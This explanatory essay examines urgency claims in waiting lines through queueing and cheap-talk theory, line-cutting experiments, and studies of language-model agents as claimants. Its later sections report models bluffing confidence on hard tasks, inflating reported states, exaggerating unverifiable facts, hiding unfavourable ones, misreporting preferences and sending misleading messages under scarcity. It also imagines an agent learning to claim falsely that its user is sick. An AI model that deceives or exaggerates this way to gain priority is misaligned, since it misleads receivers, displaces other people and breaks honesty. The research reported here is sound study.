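# AI agents that claim urgency to go ahead of people

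## Why a claim of urgency is hard to check and easy to make

People who share a scarce service usually take turns, but they make exceptions for someone who cannot wait. A traveller at the back of an airport security line tells the people ahead that her flight is about to close and asks to go first. Her boarding pass would confirm the departure time, but it would not show whether she is on her way to a funeral or could take the next flight without much trouble. The people ahead would need to know that to judge whether her hurry matters more than theirs.

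Her request is an urgency claim, a statement that waiting will harm the speaker's need more than other people's, made in order to go sooner. The person or AI agent that makes it is the claimant. How much a missed flight would harm her is private information, meaning something the claimant knows and the others cannot observe. She cannot observe their reasons for hurrying either, so even a sincere claimant can be wrong about whose need is greater.

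Elliott's *If you're standing in line at the airport, don't do this!* quotes an etiquette consultant, Jodi RR Smith, who thinks cutting in line is never acceptable but asking to go ahead is. It also quotes Nick Leighton, who complains of travellers who leave too little time on purpose because they can count on the kindness of strangers. These travellers make the same request as people who are late by accident. A reader commenting on Leff's *Airport Survival Tactics* recalled a slow passport line in Germany where people let others ahead who said they would miss their flights. Some of those let ahead were on the reader's own flight and did not seem late, while others really were short of time. This is one anecdote, and those who did not seem late may have misjudged the time.

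An AI agent, which is software built on a language model that acts for someone through the web, email and other programs, could be in the traveller's place. It might tell a studio that its user must have the last place in tonight's class, or mark its job on a shared computer as urgent. It might also send a question to an engineer whom three colleagues are waiting to see, and add that the question cannot wait. In each case the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, is somewhere else, and whoever receives the claim sees only a line of text.

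Agents that do such errands are already widely used. Meta's agent, Muse, browses the web, sends emails and books travel. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada set one up in the six weeks after its release on September 8, and that a quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping. OpenAI's agents, Dots, can also send email and make purchases. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; access had previously required at least $100 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI evaluates its agents on tasks that include finding and booking classes.

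### What first come, first served costs

Lines usually run first come, first served. This rule requires no private information, since anyone standing there can see who came first, but it doesn't account for need. Seewer (2026), in *‘Airport Dad’ faces reckoning amid long lines*, describes how Amber Campbell reached Baltimore-Washington airport more than three hours early in March 2026, stood in line with people booked on afternoon flights, and missed her morning flight by ten minutes.

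Serving jobs in the order they arrive can be wasteful. For example, two 10-minute jobs are waiting for one server. The owner of one job loses 5 units of value for each minute it waits, and the owner of the other loses 1. The less urgent job arrived first. If the server keeps that order, the more urgent job waits 10 minutes and its owner loses 50 units. If the jobs swap places, the less urgent job waits 10 minutes and its owner loses 10 units. Swapping saves 40 units, and the server works for the same amount of time either way.

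The same comparison works for jobs of different lengths. Suppose job A costs *a* per minute of waiting and takes *s* minutes, and job B costs *b* per minute of waiting and takes *t* minutes. Putting B first costs *a* × *t*, because A waits *t* minutes, and putting A first costs *b* × *s*. A should therefore go first whenever *a*/*s* is larger than *b*/*t*. This is cost-based priority, which serves first the jobs whose waiting costs most per minute of service. Queueing theorists call it the c-mu rule, where *c* is the cost of waiting per unit of time and *mu* is the service rate, or one divided by the average service time. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) credits W. E. Smith (1956) with showing that the rule is optimal when all the jobs are present at the start and their lengths are known.

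A job's length matters more than people usually acknowledge when they talk about urgency. Suppose one job takes an hour and loses 5 points for each minute it waits, while another takes ten minutes and loses 1 point per minute. The short job should go first, because the long job then loses 50 points, whereas the short job would lose 60 if it went second. The rule depends on both the harm from delay and the length of the job, and a claimant who says only "I'm in a hurry" leaves out the length.

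Sometimes whoever runs a line can see enough to put urgent cases first without asking anyone. At Westchester County Airport in New York, Elliott recounts, security staff facing a backlog began calling passengers with imminent departures to the front. The staff could not check how much waiting would hurt each passenger, so they used a stand-in they could check, departure time. Without such a stand-in, people who fear the line turn up early, because that is all that first come, first served rewards. That same March, the airport in Columbus, Ohio, was warning passengers that arriving hours ahead made the lines longer at peak times, Seewer reports. First come, first served can therefore be gamed too, but doing so takes hours of the passenger's own time.

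The rule also applies to AI agents, including those that compete for their own principal's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the findings in a news report headlined *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents with questions for one person, who can answer only one at a time. Each task has a weight for how much is lost per period of delay. If only the person can supply the answers and the agents have no other work to do, the person should take the questions in descending order of weight, which is Smith's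 rule again. Once agents can also search for answers or do other work while they wait, no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal, and adding a task can reverse which of two others should go first. An agent's accurate report of its own need therefore doesn't establish that it should go ahead of the others. The model also takes the weights as given, so it leaves open what happens when an agent states its own.

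### Why everyone gains by saying "urgent"

In the two-job example, suppose the server swaps the jobs whenever the person behind says "urgent" and the person in front does not. The person behind, whose job loses more by waiting, says it truthfully. The person in front can keep her place by saying it too, because the server goes by order of arrival when both claims are the same. Her false claim saves her a loss of 10 and causes the other person a loss of 50. The total loss is then the same as under first come, first served, and the server can no longer use the word to tell which job is more urgent.

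Haviv and Winter (2020) point out in *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* that the c-mu rule needs each customer's waiting cost, which customers may overstate when asked. Their formulas for a line with a priority class also show how the temptation to overstate grows. In this example, a single server needs 10 minutes per customer on average and is busy 80 percent of the time. Priority is free to anyone who says "urgent", and priority customers go ahead of everyone else, even someone already at the counter. The table gives the average time from arrival to departure, in minutes.

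| Share of the others who say "urgent" | Time for someone who says it | Time for someone who does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Half | 17 | 83 |
| All | 50 | 250 |

Claiming urgency is faster whatever the others do. If everyone claims it, each spends 50 minutes, the same as if the label did not exist, but a lone honest holdout spends 250. Honest agents lose more time as more of the others claim urgency, so a label that starts out meaningful can gradually spread to most requests, a process known as priority inflation.

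The table applies when senders lose nothing by making a claim and aren't bound by it, and receivers can't check it. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk. Economists usually suggest charging for priority, and Haviv and Winter cite earlier work showing that a suitable menu of prices can make it worthwhile for each customer to buy the level that matches their true cost of waiting. But a rich person who is mildly impatient can then outbid a poor person with an emergency, and people in a security line rarely sell their places.

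Prices also can't always recover all the welfare lost when only customers know how urgent their jobs are. Elmachtoub and colleagues study a server that chooses both the order of jobs and how much effort to spend on each, as a data centre does when it decides how long an AI model should reason. If most customers are patient, the best plan can be to give them short service and serve them first. No price menu can bring that about, because impatient customers would choose the faster option meant for patient ones. People misstate their need in whichever direction the rule rewards, and here they would understate it. In the simplest version of the model, with two types of customer and value proportional to effort, the best menu can lose up to a quarter of the welfare that a planner who knew how impatient each customer was would achieve.

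### What keeps such claims honest among people

If the table were the whole story, nobody would ever let a stranger through. People do, and institutions from hospitals to air traffic control act on claims they cannot check on the spot. Five safeguards help to explain why:

- In repeated dealings, people who will meet again can remember a false claim and refuse the next one.
- Reluctance to lie restrains a claimant who would never see the others again, because many people bear a lying cost, a discomfort at saying something false even if no one finds out.
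- Credentials, such as an ambulance's licence, move the check to an earlier moment, so that bystanders need only recognise the vehicle.
- Later review lets others give way immediately and leaves an authority to ask for an explanation afterwards.
- Limited budgets make each claim use up part of a fixed allowance, so that someone who spends it on a trifle has less left for an emergency.

Reluctance to lie can keep even an anonymous stranger from falsely claiming urgency, but only if the stranger has that reluctance. The safeguards of repeated dealings, later review and budgets all need someone to keep track of who claimed what, which is easy with a coworker and harder with an account that anyone can open in a minute.

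### What may differ when the claimant is an AI agent

Four differences look likely, but each still needs testing. Most of the evidence so far comes from people who used AI to write something and then sent it themselves.

A claim may carry less information once it takes almost no effort to write. A tailored plea used to take effort, which was a weak sign that the writer cared. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how this changed in job applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Before language models came into wide use, an application that was better fitted to the job by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for such tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish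 the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that AI-assisted writing made cover letters less informative, and that employers began to discount them within six months. These applications were claims about ability, whereas a plea of urgency is usually a sentence or two and never took much effort to write. The loss may therefore be smaller for such pleas, or the signal may have come from something else, such as having to ask a stranger in person.

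Software can send a claim of urgency to forty clinics in a morning, while a traveller can ask to skip only one line at a time. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in requests to public bodies, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. In some German social courts, the caseload rose 55 percent in 2025, and the courts blame AI-generated claims for much of the increase. The dataset cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused, and a few surges began before ChatGPT existed. In almost all the cases, people had a model write the text and handled the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues see no clear sign yet of agents working through the procedures on their own.

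The effect of embarrassment is harder to measure. Some weak claims are never made because asking is unpleasant. Schmitz and colleagues count the emotional toll of repeated dealings with officials among the burdens that agents can relieve, for example by absorbing rejections and making follow-up calls. This helps a disabled claimant worn out by paperwork, but it also removes a deterrent for someone who merely dislikes waiting. Whether anything similar restrains an agent is an empirical question. A model trained not to state falsehoods might refuse to tell a lie that its principal would have told without much thought.

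The user is also often absent when an agent claims urgency on their behalf. The agent may report urgency in good faith because the user typed "ASAP", or infer it from an instruction to get the booking whatever happens. It may also act before the user has thought about the matter. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask", although in one of its examples, a refund request, the agent waits for the user's approval. If an agent tells a clinic that its user cannot wait until Thursday, and the user would have been happy with Thursday, it is unclear who has lied. It is also unclear whether the clinic should next time put less trust in the user, who may know nothing about the claim, or in every other patient whose request arrives through the same software.

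## When talk costs nothing: the standard model, tried on language models

A clinic's receptionist reads in a message that a patient can't wait until Thursday. She can't check the claim, and the sender lost nothing by making it, but she may still learn something from it. How much depends on how far the sender's wishes differ from hers. Economists usually work this out with the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

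In the standard model, one side knows something and sends a free message about it, and the other side then acts in a way that affects both. In a version about urgency, each claimant has a true urgency between 0 (can wait as long as necessary) and 1 (cannot wait at all), and every value is equally likely. The claimant knows this number and the receiver does not. The receiver chooses how urgently to treat the case, on the same scale, and wants to match the true urgency. The claimant wants the receiver to treat her as *b* more urgent than she is. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the treatment it wanted and the treatment the receiver chose. With *b* = 0.12, a claimant whose true urgency is 0.40 wants a treatment of 0.52.

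The standard model assumes that even this claimant would not want a treatment of 0.95. That assumption fits someone who hopes to see a doctor tomorrow instead of Thursday, and who may not want an ambulance tonight, better than it fits people in a security line, who hardly ever mind reaching the front too soon.

### Why only coarse categories survive

If the receiver believes whatever number claimants report, the claimant at 0.40 reports 0.52 and gets exactly the treatment she wants. A receiver who notices will start subtracting 0.12, and the claimant then does best by reporting 0.64. However much the receiver subtracts, the claimant gains by adding 0.12 more, so the two never settle. The receiver therefore can't learn the exact number in an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

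Broad categories can work where exact numbers fail, because claimants can't exaggerate slightly. If the only messages are "can wait" and "urgent", a claimant who wants slightly more priority than "can wait" gives her has to say "urgent". She is then treated as an average urgent case, which may give her much more priority than she wants.

The cut-off between two categories has to lie where a claimant is indifferent between them. Take three neighbouring cut-offs *r*, *s* and *t*, in rising order. A receiver who hears the lower category knows only that the urgency lies between *r* and *s*, and does best by choosing the midpoint, (*r* + *s*)/2. For the upper category the midpoint is (*s* + *t*)/2. A claimant whose urgency is exactly *s* wants *s* + *b*, and she is indifferent when that lies halfway between the two treatments:

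*s* + *b* = (*r* + 2*s* + *t*)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives:

*t* − *s* = (*s* − *r*) + 4*b*

Each category is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. Together the categories fill the space between 0 and 1, so if there are *N* of them and the lowest has length *L*, their total length is *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since *L* must be greater than zero, *N*(*N* − 1) must be smaller than 1/(2*b*). The largest *N* that meets this condition is (√(1 + 2/*b*) − 1)/2, rounded up to a whole number.

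With *b* = 0.12, 1/(2*b*) is about 4.17, which allows at most two categories, since 2 × 1 is below that limit and 3 × 2 is above it. The lower category has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the upper has length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. Claimants below 0.26 say "can wait" and get a treatment of 0.13. The others say "urgent" and get 0.63. A claimant at 0.20 would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so she has no reason to call herself urgent.

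In this equilibrium, 74 percent of cases carry the top label, and a case at 0.27 gets the same treatment as a case at 0.99. Yet no other equilibrium between these two sides gives the receiver more information. So a receiver who finds three quarters of requests marked urgent can't conclude from that share alone that priority inflation has set in.

As *b* grows, fewer categories are possible. Two categories require 1/(2*b*) to be more than 2, and at *b* = 0.25 it is exactly 2. That leaves one category for everybody, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

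The formula gives a maximum, and the two sides may do worse. For any *b* there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which claimants' words have no connection with their need and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can improve on it alone, because the receiver has nothing to learn from the words and the claimant can't influence a receiver who ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most categories if they had to choose before the claimant learned her urgency. In that equilibrium, the receiver also does better the more alike the two sides' preferences are. But nothing in the model moves people there from babbling. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that equilibria with categories exist, but the theorem stands.

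Claimants also lose from the receiver's suspicion. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) puts the claimant's average loss at *b* = 0.12 at 0.098 under babbling and 0.050 with two categories. The loss would be only 0.014 if claimants could bind themselves to report the exact truth. They can't, because each would then gain by adding 0.12 to the true value.

All of this works only if claimants can be treated as more urgent than they want to be. In the earlier example with two jobs and one server, each owner wanted to go first, so categories of urgency can't stay informative. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks applicants how good they are, where "everyone's going to say they're a good employee." A clinic might make claims more credible by offering urgent patients something that mild cases would rather avoid, such as a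 six in the morning appointment with whichever doctor is on duty. The claim itself would still carry no penalty, but patients who could wait would have a reason not to make it.

### Eight language models in the claimant's place

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the standard model to test language models. They gave each language model the true state to six decimal places, the size of *b* and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message without an explanation. The prompt never mentioned urgency. The researchers used five values of *b*, from 0 to 0.12, and three versions of the prompt, one neutral, one with an instruction to maximise the language model's own payoff, and one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. They tested each combination on the same 200 states.

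The preregistered plan covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and took 12,000 calls. A later extension added two more prompts and four models that reason at length before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3), which brought the total to 39,569 calls. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from logged messages which true states went with which messages.

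The models reported the state plus their bias rather than a category. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of that sum, and at *b* = 0 they reported the truth. The table compares how much their messages revealed with the most that any equilibrium allows. On this scale, 0 means a message reveals nothing, and 1 means it identifies which of 20 equal bands the state lies in. The figures exclude Llama, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.

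| *b* | Most categories possible | Cases in the top category | Information, best equilibrium | Information, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 49% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 74% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the theory allows. People in laboratory versions of the game often reveal too much as well, though the models' messages were very regular. The wording of the prompt had a negligible effect. Models told to maximise their own payoff revealed about as much as models told to be honest.

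These scores do not show that the models were honest. The 99.5 percent figure pools all three wordings, so models that had just read that honesty was important still added their bias. But most messages were bare numbers, and "0.52" could mean "my urgency is 0.52", which is false, or "please treat me as 0.52", which accurately states what the sender wants. A clinic would see the difference between "she needs to be seen by Tuesday" and "she would like Tuesday", but it could not tell from a bare number which was meant.

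Adding *b* is also the sender's best strategy when the receiver takes numbers at face value. It didn't help the models here, because the program had learned that they added *b* and subtracted it. Vague categories would have given the program less information and, at *b* = 0.12, raised the sender's average loss from 0.014 to 0.050. Because vagueness would have hurt the models, the results leave open what they would do when it would help them, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge.

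The four reasoning models could use categories. When a prompt told them how many categories the best equilibrium has, they named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. Other prompts gave a number of categories that cannot exist at the given bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 percent. For the others, the test therefore can't show whether they worked out the equilibrium or filled in a known formula.

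The researchers nearly missed this ability. Their original program took the first number in each message and put them all on one scale. With the hint about categories, one message might contain "Interval 7", another an interval from 0.51 to 0.74, and a third a single number. The program read the first as 7 and the second as 0.51. At *b* = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the correct seven-category division in 80 percent of its messages, but the program scored it as a sender with two categories and an information level of 0.17. After the researchers interpreted each format separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. They also checked the text of the messages directly, without a fitted program. A booking system that sorted "priority 1" and "within 1 day" by the number alone would make a similar mistake.

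### When a receiver can subtract an exaggeration

If every claimant adds the same 0.12, a receiver who only needs to rank them doesn't have to subtract it. A claimant at 0.70 reports 0.82, a claimant at 0.40 reports 0.52, and the order is right. But if the first claimant's agent adds nothing and the second's adds 0.40, the reports are 0.70 and 0.80, and the less urgent case goes first. A receiver who knows that agents add 0.20 on average and subtracts that from both reports still gets the order wrong.

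Higher stakes can make this worse. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study senders who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can inflate their signal. As the reward for a high signal grows, the signal reveals more about the ability to inflate and less about the underlying trait. In a waiting line, as a place becomes more valuable, a strong claim may reveal more about how pushy the claimant's agent is and less about how urgent the claimant's need is.

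Claimants can also mean different things by "urgent" without trying to mislead anyone. One office may use the word for anything due this week, while another keeps it for emergencies. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) analyses senders who each have a private standard like this and incur a penalty when their report departs from it. With no penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk. With even a small penalty, there can be an equilibrium in which the receiver learns almost everything, because the senders exaggerate so much that their reports vary far more with the true state than with their private standards. But the exaggeration incurs the penalty, and the senders may end up worse off than under babbling. A person's dislike of lying can play a similar role, although in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) senders in the most extreme cases may still all send the same message.

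Even when the offset is constant, a receiver can correct for it only if it can find out how large it is. The program in the benchmark could do this because it learned from messages paired with their true states. A clinic that gives someone tomorrow's appointment never sees what would have happened if they had waited until Thursday. The doctor's findings at the appointment give some indication of how urgent the need was, but little if the patient needed the early slot because of work or childcare.

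The offset might not stay constant, either. An agent that keeps notes on which wording got its user a place could start to exaggerate more, as the theory predicts when the receiver subtracts the exaggeration it expects. The benchmark did not test this, because each call was a single message and the model never learned how the receiver responded.

### Reports of confidence from an agent that wants the job

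Reputation might restrain a sender who deals with the same receiver again. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can either do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It earns the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able or how honest the agent is, and she sees how it performs only if she gives it the task. The researchers solve the game for two rounds.

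Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game. If the user were sure that high reports were honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, and the agent could then bluff without risking its reputation. How often it bluffs depends on how fragile its reputation is and how much it values today's fee over tomorrow's. If its reputation would survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task. The agent can also benefit from underselling itself, because a user who turns it down never sees it fail, but only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

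Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks, which it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of easy tasks, which it would probably complete. If half of all tasks are hard, about 64 percent of high reports come from easy tasks, only modestly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Low reports remain trustworthy, because about 96 percent of them come from hard tasks. By the same logic, a clinic could believe an agent that says its user can wait, since the agent has little reason to make that up.

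A user can't correct for this kind of exaggeration, because a bluff looks the same as a sincere report. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68 percent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71 percent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model reported and chose her best response.

The model bluffed on 72 percent of hard tasks in situations where the theory predicts it would bluff on all of them. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the model underestimating how likely the user was to accept a high report. Its average estimate was 68 percent in situations where she was certain to accept. A model that estimated its user's trust more accurately would presumably bluff more often.

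In a further test, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82 percent, and it got 73 percent of the answers right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its reports also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as its extra confidence in right answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. The model could report any level of confidence here, so giving senders a finer scale than "high" and "low" doesn't by itself preserve the information.

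Urgency is harder to check afterwards than confidence. A user who accepts a confident agent's offer sees whether it succeeds, but a clinic that accepts an urgency claim never sees the harm that a delay would have caused. Refusing the claim would reveal more, but it could hurt the patient if the claim was true. There is therefore less evidence on which to base an agent's reputation, and agents with similar incentives might exaggerate urgency at least as much as confidence.

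Promises are easier to check than claims of urgency. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play simple two-player games over ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. With messages, the models switched between the two moves 19 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent without them, and their average payoffs were higher. These messages were also cheap talk, but a partner who reads a message about the next move soon sees that move, whereas a receptionist never sees how urgent a case was.

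### Claims that a receiver can check at a price

Many urgency claims, like that of the traveller at the airport, combine facts that someone could check with facts that nobody can. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game built around such mixtures. One language model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and tries to make a good impression. Another model, the receiver, tries to work out the facts. Half the facts can be checked, but each check lowers the receiver's score, and it can make at most eight. The sender loses points for each fact it states and receives a penalty if a check proves the statement wrong. Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing.

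To test the effect of checking, the researchers reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, under two other sets of rules. When they removed the checks and made statements free, the sender's false statements rose sharply. When they showed the receiver the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, most of the false statements disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it was shown the truth and least accurate without checks. Without checks, it also accepted claims less readily and rejected more true ones.

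An agent that expects airport staff to check its claim might therefore give the correct departure time but not mention that a later flight has empty seats. Staff would learn more by asking what happens if the passenger misses the flight, although that answer is harder to verify.

The models differed greatly in how much they exaggerated facts that nobody could check. The researchers measured exaggeration as the distance between claimed and true values, with more weight on the facts that mattered most to the sender. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.00 with both 12 and 24 facts, while Grok scored 0.38 and 0.41. A clinic that dealt with both models and corrected every claim by the average exaggeration would trust GPT-4.1 mini too little and Grok too much. It would need to know which model wrote each message, and probably which instructions the model had.

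Models that persuaded well tended to judge other models' claims poorly. Better instructions may fix some of this. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok, as a receiver, a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how many checks they had used. Grok then spent up to 19 percent less on checks and judged claims no less accurately.

### Competition and scarcity

These games have one sender and one receiver, with no queue of other people who lose when the sender exaggerates. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer to a queue, because its agents compete for limited places by submitting rankings. One of the rules it tests, the Boston mechanism, fills places from first choices before second choices, so an applicant can gain by ranking a place she is likely to get above the one she likes best. Agents that misreported their preferences under this rule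 often got better places, at the expense of others. Under another rule that was also open to manipulation, misreporting often left them worse off. The agents could see everyone's preferences and the number of places, which an agent seeking a clinic appointment normally can't. The researchers also added the analysis of misreporting after the fact, and it covers only a few sets of preferences.

The benchmark and the main part of *The Confidence Game* gave the model the truth, so they tested only whether the model would report it accurately. An agent running an errand often has to guess how urgent the errand is. The maths questions are the closest test of such guesses, and on those the model overrated its chances of answering correctly by 10 points, even when it had nothing to gain.

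Scarcity may also affect what agents say. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models traded with one another, and another model judged their messages. When an agent's stock was low, its odds of sending a message that the judge labelled misaligned were 1.58 times as high. With two other models as judges, the figure fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and neither result rules out chance. The data also can't distinguish agents that misstated facts to obtain supplies from agents that failed to check what they said. With urgency claims, a penalty might deter an agent from inventing a deadline, but an agent that never checked the deadline would need an instruction to ask its user first.

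## Waiting lines: asking strangers to let you go first

Nobody in an ordinary line has to let a stranger go first, and the stranger can seldom return the favour. Researchers have tested how often people in real lines and at a photocopier let a stranger go ahead anyway, and whether a reason or a payment makes a difference.

### Pushing in without a reason

In a study he and his colleagues published in 1986, the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent assistants into 129 lines at betting shops, railway stations and other places in New York. Dean's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* describes the procedure. An assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The assistant left when somebody objected, or after one minute. The assistants didn't claim urgency or give any other reason, so the study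 shows what people put up with when they hear no reason.

In about half of the cases, nobody in line reacted to the intruder, not even with a dirty look. People physically removed the intruder in only 10 percent of cases. When two research assistants cut in together, people objected 91 percent of the time. Objections fell to 5 percent when the intruder cut in ahead of two other assistants already in line, who separated the intruder from the nearest real customer behind.

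An intruder delays everyone behind them by the same amount, so people who cared only about their own wait would object equally wherever they stood behind the intruder. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, notes that people in Milgram's lines were far more likely to react to someone who pushed in right in front of them. The others may have thought it was the job of the person right behind the intruder to object. France Leclerc, who studied intrusions with Bernd Schmitt and Laurette Dubé, told the Los Angeles Times (1992), in *Reading Between the (Long) Lines*, that this person is under a lot of pressure. Milgram suggested that people also keep quiet because they may lose their own place if they challenge an intruder, and because a fight would delay the whole line.

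An AI agent that persuades a clinic to give its user the last appointment also displaces someone, but nobody is standing behind it in line. The patient who would have had the appointment sees only that none is left. If objections come mainly from the nearest person, agents that book by message will probably face very few objections.

Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc (1992) ran four studies of intrusions into waiting lines, one of them at Grand Central Station. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) summarizes the result: people were more likely to react to illegitimate intrusions than to legitimate ones. So a good reason seems to help. A much more famous experiment examined whether people weigh the reason or merely notice that there is one.

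### Giving a reason at the photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, ran an experiment at the photocopier of a university library in New York. An experimenter sat at a nearby table until someone put their papers on the machine, then walked up just before that person paid and asked to go first. The researchers avoided times when a line had formed, so a request normally affected only the person who heard it.

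The experimenter told all 120 people how many pages there were to copy, either 5 or 20. A third heard no reason, a third heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, and the rest heard "because I'm in a rush", which is an urgency claim. Langer and colleagues called the favour small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

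| Reason | Small favour | Large favour | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 | 37.5% of 40 |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 | 50% of 40 |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 | 62.5% of 40 |

In this experiment, an empty reason worked about as well as a good one for small favours, but no better than no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and consider its content once agreeing takes some effort. Business books and news stories often cite the experiment as proof that any reason works as well as a good one, but the results for large favours contradict this.

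The samples are too small to support much of this, as Gelman (2024) shows in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. Across the whole experiment, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and a difference of less than about twice that size could easily be luck. For small favours alone, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but with so many possible comparisons, one was likely to look impressive. The claim that the empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

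By the same calculation, the evidence for the urgency claim is slightly stronger. "I'm in a rush" raised agreement by 25 percentage points overall, with a standard error of about 11. For large favours, where a false claim would do more harm, the rise was 18 points with a standard error of about 13, so it may be due to chance.

The clearest result in the table is that people agreed to 38 of the 46 small favours but only 22 of the 74 large ones. Cost-based priority would recommend this, since it favours short jobs, but people would also do it if they simply disliked long waits. The size of the favour wasn't entirely random either, because it depended on how much each person had brought to copy. Still, the number of pages was the only part of the request that a listener could roughly check by looking.

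Folkes (1985) tested other reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*. In her first study, of 82 people, experimenters who said "because I don't want to wait" got to use the machine less often than those who said "because I feel really sick". Two more studies, of 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. These were partial replications, since Folkes did not use exactly the same conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Folkes's paper was the one Gelman found when he searched for replications.

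Folkes picked these reasons because people have some control over whether they mind waiting and none over whether they are sick. Her listeners seem to have cared about the difference, much as people in an airport line resent a traveller who chose to leave home late. So people do listen to reasons, at least sometimes. But "I feel really sick" is as easy to say as "I don't want to wait". An agent that tried both on enough receptionists and recorded which one worked could learn to say its users are sick when they aren't.

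### Offering money that few people take

An offer of money might show need in a way that words can't, because someone who will pay $10 for a place presumably expects to lose at least that much by waiting. In *A Market for Time Fairness and Efficiency in Waiting Lines*, Oberholzer-Gee (2006) offered randomly chosen customers up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers persuaded more people, but only a small minority took the money.

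The size of the offer mattered even though most people turned the cash down. Oberholzer-Gee attributes this to social concerns, including a regard for efficiency and a sense that one shouldn't exploit a shortage. Customers may have taken the offer as evidence that the stranger was desperate, so they let the person in and felt it would be shabby to charge. They may also have liked a stranger who made a generous offer.

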